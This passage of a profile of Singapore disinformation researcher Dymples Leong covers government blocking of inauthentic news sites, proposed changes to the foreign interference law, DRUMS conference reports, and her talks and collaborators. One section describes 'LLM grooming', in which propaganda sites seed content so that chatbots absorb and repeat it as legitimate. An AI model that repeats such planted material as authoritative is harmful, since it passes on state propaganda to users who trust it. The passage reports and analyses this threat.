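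The ministry did have one piece of evidence that Ang and Leong didn't report. One of the ten sites, which Chia and Yeo confirm was Alamak.io, had published a commentary falsely alleging that Singapore let other countries carry out biological warfare research on its territory. The Online Citizen's *MHA and IMDA block 10 websites citing concerns over foreign influence* (2024) dates the story to 3 September 2023 and adds that the government never issued a correction order under POFMA, its law against online falsehoods. One of Kudashev's articles has the same date, but none of these accounts identifies them as the same piece.

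The theory of information laundering would predict a false claim of this kind, and the claim makes Alamak.io the most worrying of the ten sites. But there is no sign that the claim spread.

In April 2026 the government blocked six more sites. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Six inauthentic websites blocked for potential threat* (2026), five of them were created on the same day in March 2021, went offline on 9 June 2025 and returned on 17 June with similar new designs. Four carried election news during the 2025 general election campaign, and most of those had been largely inactive before then. The sixth, sgtimes.com, called itself The Singapore Times and published an article that listed it among the country's major media.

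The burst of activity at election time is more suspicious than anything in the 2024 reports, because it suggests that someone activated the sites for the election. However, the ministry says most of the sites' Singapore content was copied from mainstream outlets, and it gives no example of a false election story.

### Is blocking justified?

Few people read these sites. Alamak.io had about 2,700 visits a month. *Singapore blocks 6 websites flagged for potential use in hostile information campaigns* (Ng, 2026) reports that the ministry told The Straits Times in 2026 that Singaporeans' exposure to the six newly blocked sites was low. But Ang and Leong compare the sites to "stores of digital ammunition" and argue that an audience can be bought. Fake accounts or "buzzers", the paid anonymous influencers common in Indonesian politics, could promote a story from an obscure site within hours.

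That is a fair account of the risk, but by October 2024 zaobaodaily.com had existed for more than four years without anyone detecting such a campaign. The argument is more convincing about the sites' potential danger than about any imminent danger.

Blocking a site before it does harm also risks punishing an innocent publisher. Ang and Leong's publications differ slightly on when to act. In the networks report, they suggest warning the public first and taking legal action once there is more evidence of malicious intent. In the commentary, written after the government had acted, they call it "prudent" to restrict the sites before anyone could use them against Singapore. Mistakenly blocking sites made up largely of copied articles and press releases would probably have done little harm. It would do more harm to a small anonymous site that did its own reporting.

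Alamak.io returned as Asianews.io, and CNA's *Russia-linked website evades Singapore government blocking with new branding, study finds* confirms that people in Singapore could still open the new site on the day the follow-up appeared. Leong and Ang still defend the block. They argue that the new site's regional focus suggests the block stopped the people behind the ten sites from targeting Singapore directly. But their evidence concerns only one of the ten, and its operator lost little, since changing the site's name and theme took three days.

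Blocking the sites in Singapore also doesn't stop people abroad from reading them. Ang and Leong worry that foreign actors could use the sites to pass off their own views as those of Singaporeans. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told The Straits Times that the authorities could never block every fake news site. He saw the order as symbolic, a way to tell the public that the threat was real.

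Ang and Leong put much of their hope in such signals. They recommend "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a deceptive tactic before they encounter it, and they want S.U.R.E. lessons to explain how harmless stories can lend credibility to a planted one. This is sensible, though few readers will look up a server address. It is more realistic to expect them to check whether a site names its owner and writers, which would have been enough to raise doubts about Alamak.io. Ang and Leong also suggest that companies regularly search for web addresses that imitate their own, as banks already do to catch fraud.

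### Changing the law

The government used the Broadcasting Act for both rounds of blocking because its newer law, the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA), didn't apply. In *Second Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill*, Faishal Ibrahim told parliament that the minister can normally issue a direction under FICA only if three conditions hold: someone is acting online for a foreign principal, or is suspected of it; the activity leads to content being published in Singapore; and the direction is in the public interest. FICA also allows some action in advance, but in 2024 the ministry said that this did not extend to websites.

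Ang and Leong also say that it is hard to act early under FICA when nobody knows who is behind a site, because the minister needs reason to think that a person is preparing a campaign for a foreign principal. They suggest stronger powers to find out who owns a site, and perhaps a lower threshold for using the law. But they warn that if the threshold seems too low, people will fear abuse and the law will be less effective.

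Critics already thought FICA too broad when parliament passed it in 2021. Jaipragas reports in *Singapore parliament passes foreign interference bill amid opposition calls for checks* that they complained the courts would have little say over how the authorities used it. In *Amendments to the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill* (2021), the opposition Workers' Party accepted the need to counter foreign interference but rejected the form of the bill. The Ministry of Home Affairs answered in *First Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill* that the powers to act against online content would not apply to foreigners who commented openly or to Singaporeans expressing their own political views, unless those Singaporeans were agents of a foreign principal. These criticisms concern FICA and not the later blocks, but they matter more if FICA is to become the tool for blocking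 websites.

In a February speech, *Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, the second minister for home affairs told parliament that using the Broadcasting Act in 2024 had not been "as timely as it should be" (Tong, 2026). He proposed amending FICA so that the government could act against websites and apps when there were "indications that they may be used" for a hostile information campaign.

Two months later, his ministry gave The Straits Times a different account of the six sites it had just blocked. The ministry said it had learned of them in 2024 and 2025 but had seen no need to act immediately, because their reach was low and nobody had used them in a campaign. The delay came partly from the time needed to investigate, which a new power to block sites would not necessarily shorten.

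The proposed test is looser than the one Ang and Leong found so hard to meet. It could plausibly cover Asianews.io because of the site's links to Alamak.io, even though Ang and Leong thought Asianews.io had broken no Singapore law.

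## What does she do beyond her own publications?

Leong gives occasional talks, has trained Home Team officers and helps produce the reports of DRUMS, an annual disinformation conference. CENS has run it since 2017 for officials, academics and non-governmental organisations. RSIS says the conference examines how disinformation, deepfakes and foreign interference affect social cohesion and national stability. Its name has recently stood for "Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears", though the D stood for "Distortions" in earlier editions.

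### Her work on the DRUMS reports

Most of Leong's known work on DRUMS has been helping to produce its written reports. After each conference, rapporteurs summarise the talks and editors turn the summaries into a report. Her earliest known role was as a rapporteur. Yang, Leong and Tan (2021) wrote up three webinars from December 2020 in *RSIS Webinar Series on "DRUMS"*, edited by Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman. Chakraborthy, Hemrajani and colleagues (2023), a team of six that included Leong, wrote up the November 2022 workshop.

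Leong probably edited the next report, RSIS's *CENS Workshop on DRUMS* (2024), with Xue Zhang. RSIS credits the two of them in its list of event reports without saying what either did, but its entries for the reports before and after it suggest that it credits editors. The entry for the 2022 workshop names two people who were not among its rapporteurs, and the entry for the 2024 conference names its two editors. *The Evolving Landscape of DRUMS* (Zhang and Leong, 2023), which the pair wrote for the school's newsletter, summarises each workshop speaker's talk in a sentence or two.

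*Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024* (Tan, Prada and colleagues, 2025), the report on the November 2024 conference, lists Leong as one of eleven rapporteurs and as co-editor with Gulizar Haciyakupoglu. She and Haciyakupoglu also edited the report on the October 2025 conference, but six colleagues wrote the summaries. That conference had 230 participants and 13 speakers, compared with 180 and 15 the year before. RSIS (2026) published the report on 17 July, more than eight months after the event, which is a long delay for talks about AI.

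Editing a report does not show that Leong agrees with it, and the speakers don't all agree with one another. In 2024, Graham Brookie of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence campaigns, said that AI had been "pervasive, but not persuasive" in that year's elections. Doowan Lee of the company EdgeTheory was much more alarmed. He described the Green Cicada network, 3,054 fake accounts run by one programmer, and said they had become the most engaged-with accounts on X within three months. Tan and colleagues give no source for this startling claim.

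The question-and-answer sessions need even more care. The rapporteurs summarise these discussions without naming who made each point, so a reader can't tell which remarks, if any, were Leong's.

Some of the talks overlap with her later research. In 2020, Hunter Marston of the Australian National University described Radio Free Myanmar, a site that imitated the American-backed outlet Radio Free Asia and invented profiles for its writers. It posted screenshots, which are harder for algorithms to check than text, and encouraged followers to copy pictures instead of forwarding them. In 2024, Leong and Ang published an investigation of sites that imitate real news outlets. The conference has given her regular contact with cases from outside Singapore, though there is no evidence that Marston's talk led to the investigation.

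### What the 2025 speakers said about AI

Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, gave the keynote. He described "AI-first actors", groups that design influence operations around generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). According to RSIS's summary, these groups have money and technical skill and make content for companies, political groups and states. They can produce propaganda in bulk, but much of it is poor, and people seem to engage less with each piece.

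Watts thought fake audio had been more effective than other AI content. It also takes less training data and computing power to make. He expected people to be more likely to believe a deepfake if they weren't familiar with the person it imitated, or if they came across it in private, with nobody to check it with. Misleading claims also spread more easily during a disaster. People who are frightened and alone would still be vulnerable even with better tools, but his view of quality is the most likely to be out of date, because he was speaking in October 2025 and the tools have improved quickly.

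Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that how a fake is distributed matters more than how sophisticated it is. She said that many AI fakes are easy to debunk, and that they spread when they fit a story people already believe about their nation. She gave the example of party workers who join WhatsApp groups and become trusted members. When one of them posts a false claim, others may feel obliged to respond or pass it on, especially if a senior relative has already shared it.

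Udupa's argument is in tension with Leong's 2023 article in The Diplomat, which treated the growing supply of deepfakes as a threat in itself. It is more consistent with Leong and Ang's later argument that fake accounts and paid influencers can quickly find an audience for an obscure website. If Udupa is right, a government will achieve more by disrupting the people who distribute false stories than by detecting fakes. But distribution is also hard to disrupt. Participants in the discussion after her panel noted that labels and limits on forwarding had done little to reduce sharing.

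Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore reported that one in three respondents to a survey regularly encountered AI-manipulated content in the run-up to Singapore's 2025 general election. She suggested that the share was not higher because political actors had shown restraint, a 2024 law on online election advertising had deterred them, and some fakes were too realistic for voters to recognise.

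But if voters missed the best fakes, the survey understates how many they saw. It could also overstate the number, since suspicious voters may have mistaken genuine videos for fakes. RSIS doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question. The figure is better evidence of how often people thought they had seen AI content than of how much was circulating.

Ben Schultz of the American Sunlight Project (spelled "Shultz" in the RSIS conference programme) spoke about "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda so that the large language models behind chatbots absorb and repeat it. Schultz said that Kremlin-controlled websites publish articles in less common languages such as Gaelic and Māori, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek then present them as legitimate search results. Presumably this works because chatbots have few other sources in those languages. He also said the network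 had expanded from Europe to other countries, including Singapore.

McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had described a similar cycle at the 2024 conference, in which AI fills fake local news sites with articles and chatbots then cite those sites as authoritative. Alamak.io, one of the sites Leong and Ang investigated, had few visitors, but a site like it could reach many more people if a chatbot repeated its stories. Neither conference report covers how often chatbots do this, so the size of the problem is unclear.

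Some evidence from 2024 also suggested that chatbots are a poor source of local news. Kokil Jaidka of the National University of Singapore compared results from ChatGPT and Google News. For Singapore, two of the 23 Google News results were relevant, and none of the 23 ChatGPT results were. The numbers are small, and Google News also did poorly. More worryingly, people using chatbots in English still considered them less biased and more credible than ordinary search.

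Fact-checkers at the 2025 conference had a more practical worry. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, warned that AI fakes could overwhelm people who check claims by hand. Her warning is compatible with Udupa's scepticism, because even a fake that persuades almost nobody takes time to check. Schultz described a Russian network called Matryoshka that deliberately wastes journalists' and academics' time by asking them to check things.

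AI was not central to every case. Surachanee Sriyai of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre, said that neither government used it in the 2025 border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. Other people did, and one deepfake image showed a Cambodian spokeswoman being overly friendly with Hun Sen, the president of the country's senate. The governments mainly competed to speak first, and Thailand's official announcements lagged behind what was spreading online.

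### Talks and training

RSIS lists five talks and training sessions on Leong's profile.

| Date | Host or course | Role and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2017 | Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy | Speaker, on behavioural insights and technology for tackling misinformation |
| 24 January 2018 | Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy | Speaker, on challenges in implementing Singapore's e-infrastructure |
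| 22 August 2023 | Center for International Trade and Security, University of Georgia, US | Speaker, at a meeting on Russian malign influence and international security |
| 28 September 2023 | Home Team Senior Command and Staff Course | Trainer, on what disinformation and fake news mean for the Home Team |
| 14 November 2023 | CSIS Indonesia (a Jakarta think tank) and Google | Discussant, at a roundtable on regional responses to disinformation in Southeast Asia |

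The list has a gap of more than five years and then three events in twelve weeks. RSIS last updated the profile nine days after the third event, so the cluster may partly reflect when somebody revised the page. The entries give the events' subjects but not what she said. She and Ang were looking up Alamak.io's visitor numbers three months after the meeting on Russian influence.

No record of a later talk is readily available. RSIS does not list her as a speaker at the 2024 or 2025 DRUMS conferences or at its 2025 workshop on hybrid threats. She may well have spoken elsewhere, particularly at closed training courses, which rarely publish a programme.

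### Press coverage

The clearest example of the press using Leong's work is a CNA story of 5 June 2025 about the return of Alamak.io as Asianews.io. CNA quoted her and Ang jointly, and at least some of the quotations match a commentary the two published the same day, so the story is probably a report on their research rather than an interview.

CNA itself asked the Ministry of Home Affairs whether it would act against the new site. The ministry said it was already monitoring Asianews.io and that, unlike Alamak.io, the site had not so far posed as a Singaporean website, carried inauthentic content about Singapore or targeted Singaporeans. This fits what the researchers had found and helps explain why the site was still accessible.

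CNA has also published op-eds in which Leong makes her own arguments, so a search for her name there may return these as well as the 2025 story, which is a journalist's account of joint research. Ang, rather than Leong, spoke to The Straits Times when it covered the first ten blocked websites in October 2024. Interviews with Leong alone are hard to find, and RSIS lists none on her profile.

### Her main collaborators

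Leong's regular collaborators are all colleagues from RSIS. Most of them worked with her on more than one project.

| Colleague | Joint work |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Ang | Two reports on foreign interference (2020); investigations of inauthentic news sites (2024 and 2025) |
| Gulizar Haciyakupoglu | Survey of responses to false news (2018); the two 2020 reports; reports on the 2024 and 2025 DRUMS conferences |
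| Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman | The 2018 survey; the two 2020 reports; op-ed on US-China technological rivalry (2020); DRUMS webinar report (2021) |
| Jennifer Yang | The 2018 survey; the two 2020 reports; DRUMS webinar report (2021) |
| Teo Yi-Ling | The two 2020 reports; op-ed on data brokers (2020) |
| Xue Zhang | Report and newsletter article on the 2023 DRUMS workshop; working paper on government measures against falsehoods (2025) |

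The 2020 reports on foreign interference, by Abdul Rahman and colleagues, involved everyone in the table except Zhang. Leong's later work is mostly with one or two colleagues at a time: Ang on websites, Haciyakupoglu on the conference and Zhang on government policy.

Ang is listed first on the 2024 website commentary and Leong on the 2025 follow-up, but the order of names doesn't show who traced the servers or wrote the text. Ang also heads Leong's centre, so they are not simply two independent researchers working together.

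Several names vary between publications. Jennifer Yang also appears as Jennifer Yang Hui, and the 2021 webinar report lists Leong as Dymples Leong Suying. Leong's fellow rapporteur Eugene Tan, also listed as Tan E Guang Eugene, is not the Singapore Management University law professor of the same name who commented on the blocked websites.
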